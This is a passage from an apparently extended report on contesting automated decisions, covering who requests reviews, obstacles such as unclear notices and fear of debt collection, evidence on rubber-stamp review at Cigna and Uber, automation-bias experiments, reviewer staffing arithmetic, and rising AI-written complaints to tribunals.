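Some owners appealed without doing anything themselves, because condominium associations often appeal for every owner in a building. Most condominiums are in majority-white neighbourhoods. In the Loop, the centre of Chicago, owners or their associations appealed 96% of home valuations in 2021, compared with 3% in West Englewood, a poor and mostly Black area. These group appeals make the difference in individual behaviour look larger than it is. They also suggest that one organisation with a list of affected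 people can raise a low request rate close to 100%. A trade union whose members all work through one platform could do the same.

The link with income also doesn't hold everywhere. In the northern suburbs, owners in the poorest neighbourhoods appealed 64% of valuations when the county reassessed their homes, four times the rate in Chicago neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The group was small, about 3,700 homes, and those suburbs had more white residents, but low income alone evidently doesn't stop people from appealing.

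### Evidence that points the other way

Credit-report disputes reverse the usual pattern. The CFPB found that among car loans opened between 2012 and 2019, 2.8% of accounts in majority-Black areas had a dispute on the borrower's credit report, compared with 0.8% in majority-white areas. For nearly every kind of credit it examined, the rate was more than twice as high in majority-Black areas. Younger people and those with low credit scores also had more disputes.

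The 2.8% and 0.8% are shares of all accounts, not just accounts with errors, so they depend on both how often errors occur and how often people dispute them. Errors would have to be 3.5 times as common in majority-Black areas if people everywhere disputed them at the same rate, or residents there would have to be 3.5 times as likely to dispute an error if errors were equally common. The first explanation seems more plausible given the evidence from insurance and property taxes, but the truth could lie between the two or outside that range. People with low scores also have more to gain from removing a bad entry, and credit-repair companies may file some of the disputes.

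The group that fared worst in the original decisions can therefore have a high request rate. A regulator who looked only for groups that rarely complain would miss that group.

Mitchell and Phillips (2002), in *Applications, Denials, and Appeals for Social Security Disability Insurance*, followed 4,583 Americans in their fifties and early sixties from 1992 to 2000. Poorer and less healthy people were more likely to apply for disability benefits. About half of those refused appealed or applied again, but neither income, health, nor any other characteristic reliably predicted who did.

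The sample was too small to detect modest differences reliably. About 8% of the 4,583 applied and roughly half of those were refused, leaving about 90 people in each comparison group. With groups that size, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be missed. The result also covers only people who had managed to complete a disability application. Those who find official forms hardest may have dropped out earlier, which may have made the remaining applicants more alike.

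### Why people let a decision stand

In March 2026 DWP, the British benefits department, published *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations*, based on interviews with 37 people who had received a decision on Personal Independence Payment (PIP). Of these, 17 had asked for a mandatory reconsideration and 20 had not. The
paper gives a fuller account of that choice than any of the statistics, but it covers too few people to show how common each reason is, and the researchers didn't follow up on outcomes.

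The decision letter explains how to dispute the result, but some people who hadn't asked for a reconsideration couldn't remember reading about it. Others understood only after rereading the letter several times or getting help. Facebook groups, charities or relatives often supplied the missing information. A notice therefore doesn't guarantee that people will know about the right, and those without such contacts are less likely to find out another way. In Gupta's survey, 45% of Americans who hadn't appealed a denial of care said they weren't sure they had the right to, and 40% weren't sure whom to contact.

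Cost and time stopped others. The PIP process was free, but people had to find a printer, post their evidence or wait on the phone, in one case for about an hour and 45 minutes. Some couldn't get a specialist's appointment before the deadline. These tasks may be hardest for sick people, so the condition that entitles someone to the benefit can also keep them from contesting a refusal.

Although the overall rates were similar, the obstacles differed between rich and poor. In Gupta's survey, 58% of the lowest-income people who left a bill unchallenged were unsure of their right to challenge it, compared with 45% of the highest-income people. More than a third of the highest-income group said they lacked the time, and more than a third said the amount wasn't worth the trouble. Fewer than a quarter of the lowest-income group gave each reason. A clearer notice would help poorer patients more,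 and a quicker procedure might mainly help richer ones.

Several PIP claimants were worn out by the application and assumed that a challenge would be even harder. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," one said. Such fatigue should matter less for online loan applications, which take a few minutes, but it could matter a great deal for an automated benefit decision that follows months of paperwork.

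Many people also expect to lose. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, this was one of the main reasons privately insured people gave for not appealing. Whether they are right depends on the scheme. A Medicare Advantage patient with a good case who gives up is probably making a mistake, because insurers there reverse most appealed denials. A PIP claimant who expects a reconsideration to fail is usually right, but giving up at that stage also means missing the tribunal, where the odds are better.

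Fear of debt collection can lead people to pay a disputed bill instead of waiting for a review. Participants in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups said that clinics had threatened to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors while the insurer considered the appeal. One man paid for refused laboratory tests because he worried about his credit record. A right to review helps less if the decision takes effect while the person waits, and pausing collection would remove this reason to give up. Some PIP claimants felt vulnerable describing their condition to a stranger by phone and would have preferred to do it online, while others found talking easier than typing.

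A language barrier can cause a wrong decision and also keep the person from contesting it. One claimant's interpreter was cut off 20 minutes into the assessment, and the claimant couldn't finish explaining. That claimant and others with interpreter problems did ask for a reconsideration. But people who spoke English as a second language needed relatives or translation apps to read the letter and make the request. Someone without that help might have the same faulty assessment and never object. Language barriers may also help explain why a very small share of early Oversight Board appeals came from sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, although the Board's counts don't show how much language contributed.

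People who felt that the decision dismissed their experience were more likely to ask for a reconsideration, and a few mainly wanted to complain and hardly expected a different result. People who had already thought they were ineligible generally accepted the refusal. A person's confidence before the decision can therefore affect whether they ask for review as much as the quality of the decision does, and members of a group that has learned to expect refusals may accept wrong ones.

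### Experiments that raised the number of appeals

Economists have tested several ways of encouraging property-tax appeals by giving randomly chosen owners information or help. In *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) found that the expected savings and the trouble of filing each significantly affected whether households protested their tax. Their mailed step-by-step guide raised the share that protested by about five percentage points, according to a summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*.

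*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports that households became more likely to see the system as unfair when they learned how often the richest 1% appealed, but they didn't appeal more themselves. Learning how often similar households appealed didn't affect whether they appealed either, but information about the likely savings did. An organisation that wants more people to use a review could start by printing on the refusal letter the share of requests that succeed and the typical gain.

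*Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) reports on an experiment in Indianapolis, where only 40% of Black and Hispanic homeowners knew they could appeal their property taxes, compared with 64% of other homeowners. Minority owners were 75% more likely to say they wanted to appeal, but without help they were 16% less likely to do so.

The researchers told some owners the average savings from appealing. A second group also got a step-by-step guide, and a third got the information, the guide and a form of insurance that paid out if they appealed and saved less than $75 in tax. Minority owners didn't respond to the information about savings, but the insurance raised their appeal rate by 14.4 percentage points compared with the second group. Other owners appealed more when they got the information, and the insurance had no further effect. The researchers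 conclude that minority owners doubted the county would treat them fairly. An average gain means little to someone who expects to do worse than average, but the insurance paid out even if the appeal failed.

Women in the comparison group were 43% less likely to appeal than men. Information about the savings more than tripled women's appeal rate and closed the gap, so they seem to have appealed less mainly because they underestimated what they could gain.

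The help increased successful appeals among non-minority owners but not among minority owners, and the increase was statistically significant for men but not for women. The extra appeals by minority owners may have been weaker, but when the researchers wrote to county assessors asking for help with an appeal, the assessors were less likely to answer minority homeowners, even those who said they had evidence that their valuation was too high. The minority owners' pessimism therefore had some basis. A campaign that only increases the number of requests may disappoint most of the people who make them.

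In the newest test, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people contest a property valuation (*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*). They recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, and gave all of them a website with filing instructions and evidence about their own property. Half also got a chatbot that answered questions about their case, and 78% of those used it. The share who appealed without hiring an agent rose from 41.4% to 50.5%. Since both groups already had the instructions, the chatbot seems to have helped mainly by letting people judge which evidence supported their case.

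The gain was smaller for less-advantaged households, so the chatbot may have widened the gap while raising the total. This difference is uncertain because the 645 households were split into small subgroups. The participants were also unusually motivated. The researchers mailed 45,200 invitations to recruit them, and about two in five appealed even without the chatbot. The chatbot might have a larger effect on people who would otherwise never start an appeal, or those people might not use it at all.

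No comparable trial appears to exist for automated loan refusals or for PIP. The claimants DWP interviewed suggested changes that would be cheap to test, such as enclosing the reconsideration form with the decision letter and letting people make the request online. DWP could send the form to a random half of refused claimants and compare how many in each half asked for a reconsideration and how many won. Horný has similarly proposed that insurers offer an online form that patients can fill in at any hour.

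### Help before the decision

Representation can reduce the number of reviews and still leave people better off. American disability claimants have long used lawyers and other representatives at hearings, and now increasingly hire them when they first apply. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) estimated the effect of this early help.

Representatives choose their clients, so simply comparing applicants who have one with those who don't would mislead, as with lawyers in deportation cases. The study instead used a change in the market. When judges began allowing fewer claims, law firms that specialised in hearings lost income, and some looked for new clients among first-time applicants. Applicants in areas where those firms were strong became more likely to have a representative for reasons unrelated to their own cases.

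For applicants whose representation depended on where the firms worked, having a representative raised the chance of an award at the first decision by 23 percentage points and cut the chance of an appeal by 45 points. It did not detectably change the chance of eventually getting the benefit. Roughly half of the avoided appeals would therefore have succeeded, so those applicants got their money sooner, and the rest would probably have failed. Representation shortened the whole process by 316 days on average.

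The drop in appeals here was good news because the final awards held steady. If an organisation reported only that its request rate had halved, an outsider couldn't tell whether the same had happened there or people had given up. Finding out would require following the same applicants to their final result, as this study did.

The market for such help depends on the money at stake. Representatives in disability cases get paid out of the benefits owed for past months, and only if they win. A refused loan or a deleted post produces no back payment, so few lawyers would take the case on those terms. But much of what the representatives did may not require a lawyer. Nearly all the extra early awards went to people whose medical condition, once documented, qualified automatically under the agency's rules. The agency could request the same documents itself, or software could flag missing evidence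 before anyone refuses an application.

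## What reviewers do with a case

Persuading more people to request a review helps only if reviewers examine their cases properly. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that under the EU guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the software's output. The same standard applies whether the reviewer checks a decision before it takes effect or on request. The GDPR sets no standards for reviewers' qualifications or performance, and the person requesting a review has no influence over who does it.

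Reviewers also need the reasons for the first decision, enough time, and some assurance that disagreeing won't count against them. Any of these can be missing, and the organisation's records usually contain signs of it.

| What the reviewer needs | How it goes missing | What the records may show |
|---|---|---|
| The full file | The reviewer gets only a score, or a short code in place of the person's letter, as in American credit disputes | Nobody opened the documents before deciding |
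| Reasons for the first decision | The software gives a result without the factors behind it | Review notes repeat the result and discuss nothing else |
| Time | Managers set targets that suit the simplest cases | Long files take no longer than short ones |
| Competence | A generalist checks a specialist's decision or a complex model | Reviewers rarely ask for advice or more evidence |
| Authority | Only a manager can approve a reversal, or the reviewer may check only procedure | Reviewers propose changes that never happen |
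| No penalty for disagreeing | Managers count slow cases or reversals against staff | Careful reviewers get poor appraisals |

The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. They risk more by overriding it than by agreeing with it. A bank employee who approves a loan the system refused will probably hear about it if the borrower defaults, but one who wrongly confirms a refusal will probably never hear about the mistake.

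### Seconds, minutes and hours

The best-documented example of reviewers lacking time comes from Cigna, an American insurer accused of denying claims in batches. Its PxDx software checks whether Cigna covers the billed test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis code. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal records that ProPublica examined, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patient's file.

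At that pace, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. These doctors were approving initial decisions, not answering appeals, which Cigna estimated only 5% of people would file.

Cigna replied that the tool does simple code-matching without AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already been treated when their claims are checked, and the doctor who ordered the treatment can resubmit the claim with another code. These points limit the harm, but they don't show that anyone examined the other 6%. A better defence is that a doctor has nothing to add if coverage depends only on a code.

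Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified.

In 2025 a federal judge let a lawsuit over PxDx go ahead. The patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. In the judge's paraphrase, Cigna argued that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this conflicted with the plans' plain language (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). He ruled only that the claim was plausible, without deciding what Cigna had done.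 In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the schedule then in force set the trial for the end of November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

Cigna's doctors also decided other cases one at a time, often after a nurse had recommended denial. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients'* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly spreadsheet that gave a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization request. Cigna called this an average, but former Cigna doctors understood it as a maximum. The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a score. The reporters reproduced 87% of the scores by multiplying a doctor's cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked.

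Debby Day, one of the slower doctors, caught several mistakes by reading the files. In one appeal, Cigna had refused a test on the grounds that it was unnecessary for a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus. In 2020 her managers told her to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. She says she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions and nobody would tell her. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee. It says it expects thorough reviews and uses the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing.

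Time pressure probably pushes reviewers towards whichever answer takes less work. Day said denying was easier because the nurse had already drafted the wording, while Cigna said approving everything would be quicker. Among American disability judges, the pressure may favour the claimant. In 2007 the Social Security Administration's chief judge asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, which leaves about three hours per case to read the file, hold a hearing and reach a decision. The judges' union sued, arguing that the target encouraged awards because a refusal takes longer to justify. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2015 without deciding whether that was true.

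Content moderators have far less time. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2022 that a contractor in Nairobi expected Facebook moderators to decide on each item within about 50 seconds. Auditors in Phoenix rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and the target was 95% accuracy, according to Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019). A moderator who disagreed with the auditor lost points, even on a close call. Fifty seconds may be enough to judge a nude photograph but far too little for a long video or a joke in dialect. Platforms don't appear to publish separate targets for complaints.

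### The Uber rulings

A court has to decide from outside whether a reviewer did anything useful. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this on 4 April 2023 in the case of four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud and argued that software had made the decisions. The ruling was one of three linked rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber said that its software only flagged accounts, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. In 2021, a lower court accepted this process as meaningful human intervention, the law firm De Clercq reports. But the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, the barrister Turner (2023) notes.

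The court reached that conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and nothing showed that the staff had contacted the drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a human had probably been involved in that case (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). An interview can bring in facts that the software lacked, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind.

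The ruling also put the burden of proof on Uber, because a driver can't see what happened inside the company. But the court limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. A person has no such right if a human made the final choice, even if the algorithm played a crucial part. The three drivers won the right to an explanation, but according to Eurofound, a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply.

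In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over a wider set of decisions. It found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). Uber is appealing. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also points out that drivers could dispute a suspension. But a suspended driver loses income immediately, and a later review may not replace it.

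### When people check a machine's output

Even reviewers with time and authority may trust a machine's output too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept that output when the evidence or one's own judgement should count against it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people suggestions that include deliberate errors.

In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

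Training may not prevent this. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make reviewers less watchful for the rest.

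An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is closer to the case of the lender in Leeds. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. As with the Home Office's visa tool, a reviewer who looks at one application at a time can hardly see a pattern of discrimination.

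Explanations of a model's output have helped reviewers less than lawmakers might hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, the loss was 9.1 points. That difference could easily be chance, even though some of the images should have made the bias obvious.

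How an organisation sets up the work can matter more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI-generated labels. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Reviewers will probably confirm more decisions if a reversal requires a form and a memo while a confirmation takes one click. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it, though they liked that design least. A lender could similarly hide the original outcome from its reviewers until they have made their own decision.

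Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and people followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. People may defer to any answer already on the file, whether it came from a machine or a person. If so, the low rate at which DWP officials change their colleagues' disability decisions is a better guide to AI review than it first appears.

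Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they didn't know about the fault. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

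The freedom to override also lets people replace right answers with wrong ones. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked.

### When a complaint brings something new

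Most of these experiments test people who see roughly what the machine saw and have no reason to doubt its output. A person who asks for a review supplies a reason, and often a document or an explanation that the software never had. Reviewers should therefore find more errors in contested cases than the experiments suggest. The earlier evidence fits this, since many PIP decisions were overturned because of claimants' own accounts, and most successful appeals by small British firms relied on better information.

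But that advantage covers only some kinds of error. If the software misses a second income, the applicant can send payslips for the reviewer to check. If the model gives too much weight to a postcode, the applicant may not know, and the reviewer has only the score to check. That reviewer is in the same position as the people in the experiments, except that disagreeing is more awkward because it means contradicting a decision their employer has already announced.

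No one appears to have tested reviewers on the same wrong decisions with and without a complaint attached. A lender or benefits agency could do this cheaply, and the results would show how much of the benefit comes from the complaint itself.

### Ben Green's argument

The scholar Ben Green thinks evidence like this should change the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they make faulty systems look acceptable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

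1. Governments use algorithms for important decisions despite known problems, such as errors, bias and an inability to handle unusual circumstances.
2. Many policies answer these problems by requiring a human to oversee the algorithm.
3. That answer works only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
4. The evidence shows that people generally can't do this reliably, and that explanations don't solve the problem.
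5. The requirement still reassures the public, and lets agencies and software vendors blame the employee at the end of the process when something goes wrong.
6. Policies that require human oversight therefore help legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them.

Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public or its representatives approve it.

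The fourth premise is weaker for review on request than for routine sign-off. Green writes mainly about officials who decide with an algorithm's advice, not reviewers who receive a complaint and new documents. The Allegheny staff also show that people can provide useful oversight when they have independent information. Reviewers who catch only 40% of wrong decisions still help the people affected by those decisions.

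The fifth premise is political and harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without a human in the process. Recent law in Britain and California gives it some support. As described earlier, organisations there are freed from other restrictions if they offer human review, and neither legislature nor regulator required proof that reviewers catch errors.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, accept much of the criticism but would keep human intervention. They want organisations to show, before and during a system's use, that this intervention is meaningful, using the impact assessments the GDPR already requires. Green's proposal is similar, but theirs leaves the organisation to assess itself. Green makes a good case that the option of asking for a review does not justify permitting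 a doubtful system. He gives less reason to remove that option once the system is in use.

### Quality review for American veterans

An organisation can also misjudge its own reviewers. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from American veterans who have been refused benefits. For nearly 15 years, it had a team of lawyers check a random 5% of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision. Veterans didn't have to request the check, and people made all the decisions.

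Because the programme selected cases at random, Daniel Ho and colleagues could measure its effect by comparing checked and unchecked decisions among nearly 600,000 cases (*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, 2019). If the checks worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the checked decisions to the federal veterans' court, or the court should have overturned fewer of them. The study found no appreciable difference in either, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

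This is probably because the Board used the same programme to report its accuracy. The small share of cases checked can't be the reason, because the study looked at what happened to the checked decisions. Every error the lawyers flagged lowered the reported accuracy, and they flagged only errors that seemed beyond reasonable dispute. The Board could therefore report accuracy above 90%, while the court found fault with most of the appealed decisions it considered. The court saw only decisions that veterans chose to appeal, but that doesn't affect the comparison between checked and unchecked cases.

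The lawyers had the file, legal training and a chance to intervene before any harm occurred, but they had no reason to look closely. A bank that judges its lending software by how rarely reviewers reverse its decisions would similarly discourage those reviewers from looking closely.

### Signs of a rubber stamp

A reversal rate near zero is the most obvious warning sign, but it could also mean that the decisions were good, or that the organisation conceded the strong cases before they reached a reviewer. The rules may also limit what a reviewer can find wrong, as in Britain's administrative review of visa refusals. An outsider can test these explanations by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of the upheld cases.

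Uniform handling times suggest that reviewers aren't reading the files, since a 200-page file should take longer than a two-page one. But the cases may be alike, for instance if one software fault led to thousands of people being refused for the same reason. Recorded times may also leave out work that staff do before opening the case on screen. Comparing handling times by file length, and between upheld and reversed cases, is more informative than an average.

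*Copied reasons* could come from a reviewer who pasted the original refusal into a new letter, or from a careful organisation that uses standard wording because lawyers have checked it and people understand it. The important question is whether the letter deals with the evidence the person sent. Varied wording proves little now that AI can write a different letter for every case. Even a specific reason can make no sense, as in the letter that upheld van Terheyden's refusal. An order with no reasons, such as an affirmance without opinion, gives an outsider even less to check.

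A high reversal rate is not proof of careful review either, because reviewers can also rubber-stamp cases in the applicant's favour. David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in the 2010 fiscal year and awarded benefits in all but four. He later pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from a lawyer whose clients he approved.

Planting errors is a more direct test. Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A lender could similarly give its reviewers some invented applications with decisions known to be wrong. The share they corrected would be an estimate of r_w, the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision, though probably too high, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

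## What happens when decisions multiply

A careful review takes time, and software can produce refusals much faster than an organisation can hire people to look at them again. The number of reviewers needed depends on five quantities:

reviewers needed = decisions × adverse share × request rate × hours per review ÷ hours per reviewer

Suppose an organisation makes 10 million decisions a year and 8% of them are adverse, about the same share as in Medicare Advantage. People contest 10% of the adverse decisions, and each review takes 45 minutes. After holidays, training and meetings, a full-time reviewer has perhaps 1,400 hours a year for cases. The 800,000 adverse decisions would then lead to 80,000 requests and 60,000 hours of work, so the organisation would need about 43 reviewers.

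The table shows what happens if decisions increase a hundredfold, first with the same request rate and then with half of all refused people asking for a review.

| Decisions a year | Request rate | Requests | Reviewers needed at 45 minutes a case | Time per case with 43 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 80,000 | 43 | 45 minutes |
| 1 billion | 10% | 8 million | about 4,300 | 27 seconds |
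| 1 billion | 50% | 40 million | about 21,400 | 5 seconds |

Twenty-seven seconds is too short for anyone to read a bank statement and a letter, and is roughly half the time Facebook's moderators in Nairobi had for each item.

### Why waits grow so suddenly

The 43 reviewers would only just keep up, because their cases would fill more than 99% of their working hours. People wait longer when reviewers have less spare time.

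In the simplest queue model, a single reviewer takes cases in order, requests arrive at random, and some cases take much longer than others. The reviewer's load is the share of working time that the cases fill. The average wait before the reviewer opens a case is then:

average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

The last term, 1 − load, is the reviewer's spare time, the only time for catching up after a busy week, so halving it roughly doubles the wait. It also determines how long an old backlog lasts. The last column of the next table starts with a backlog of ten weeks' work, about what the British benefits department had outstanding in PIP reconsiderations in October 2026.

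| Load | Average wait, one reviewer, 45-minute cases | Time to clear a ten-week backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 20 weeks |
| 80% | 3 hours | 50 weeks |
| 90% | 7 hours | 100 weeks |
| 95% | 14 hours | 200 weeks |
| 99% | 74 hours | 1,000 weeks |

A team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a single reviewer, because its members rarely all get stuck on long cases at once. With 43 reviewers at 99% load, the average wait in this model is about an hour and a half. Random variation therefore can't explain the waits of weeks or months in benefits and immigration. Those delays probably arose because requests exceeded capacity for long periods and reviewers then had too little spare time to clear the backlog.

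If requests rise by just 10% and the organisation hires nobody, the 43 reviewers fall behind by nearly 8,000 cases in a year, or about five weeks' work. To keep the load at 90%, the organisation would have needed 48 reviewers from the start. Managers under pressure to save money may well see the extra five as idle.

### Does a hundredfold increase really need 4,300 reviewers?

It might need far fewer. Many of the added decisions could be approvals. If only 1% of the extra 990 million decisions were adverse, requests would rise to about 1.07 million, 13 times as many as before instead of 100 times. Many of the rest could be trivial, and people seem less inclined to contest those. Facebook users complained about only 3.6% of spam removals.

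The cost per decision also stays the same. If a reviewer costs £60,000 a year, human review adds about 26p to each decision, whether the organisation makes 10 million or a billion. That rises to about £1.29 if half of the people refused contest the decision. A lender could afford that on a £5,000 loan, but a platform probably couldn't, or wouldn't, pay it on a deleted comment.

Even if software becomes much more accurate, errors and review requests can still increase as decisions multiply. With 100 times the decisions and a tenth of the error rate, there are ten times as many wrong decisions. Requests grow even more, because people also contest correct decisions. In the earlier example, 10% of adverse decisions were wrong, and people requested review of 20% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. If the error rate drops to 1% and people behave as before, the overall request rate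 falls only from 6.5% to about 5.2%, so 100 times as many decisions would bring about 79 times as many requests.

The reviewers' task would also get harder. With the improvement, the share of contested decisions that are wrong would fall from nearly one in three to about one in 26, and a reviewer who has confirmed 25 refusals in a row may not look closely at the next one. If reviewers still reversed 10% of the correct decisions, three-quarters of their reversals would be mistakes. Both problems would ease if people came to trust the more accurate system and contested fewer of its correct decisions, but that may not happen.

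### AI lowers the cost of contesting

The calculations so far are mostly based on a constant request rate. That rate may rise, because AI now does much of the work that used to discourage people from requesting a review.

American patients can already get help appealing insurance denials. Claimable, launched in 2024, charges $50 for an appeal letter with medical and legal arguments, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. A rival, Fight Health Insurance, writes letters free for individual patients and charges medical practices, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

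Patients could appeal many more insurance denials than they do. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, and patients appeal fewer than 1% of such denials. If they appealed 10% and each appeal took 45 minutes to review, insurers would need roughly 4,600 full-time reviewers, compared with fewer than 500 now.

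POZ reports that Claimable puts its success rate at 75%, while patients in general lose more than half of their appeals. The gap doesn't show how much the letters help, because the 75% is the company's own figure and people who pay $50 for a letter may have stronger cases or more expensive treatments at stake than the average patient.

Outside insurance, the widest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). It covered 12 countries and found 84 surges in demand, across 11 of them, that officials or other credible sources had blamed on AI. In nearly all of these, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, received 55% more cases in 2025, and some of the letters in those disputes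 ran to more than 4,000 pages. The survey included only surges already attributed to AI, so its count can't show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused.

Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal where employees can contest a dismissal, shows how hard that second question is. It used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. In the ten months to April 2026 it received 44,039, a pace of about 53,000 a year (Fair Work Commission, *General Manager statement*, 2026). Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, replied that nobody had yet established whether, or how far, AI was responsible.

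Research for the commission has since found that about 40% of 408 surveyed applicants used generative AI to prepare or manage their cases (HRD, *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*). Annual cases have risen by about 22,000, also roughly 40% of the current total. AI users could therefore account for the whole rise only if almost none of them would have filed without AI. That seems unlikely, so AI probably explains only part of the increase, unless many applicants used it without saying so.

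Other bodies report similar growth:

- Claims to British employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 (Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*).
- Complaints to Australia's financial complaints authority passed 30,000 in the first three months of 2026, 23% more than a year before (Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*).
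- Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, also mentions a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness among consumers.
- The Administrative Court, which hears judicial reviews, received 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. The judge in charge suspects that people without lawyers are using AI. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, note that this would be striking, since one would expect AI to affect free complaint schemes more than a court.

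Platforms don't appear to report how many complaints people write with AI, and caseloads can evidently multiply without it. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. During that year, it began to cover Instagram and account suspensions, and campaign groups sent it more cases.

### Are the extra cases any good?

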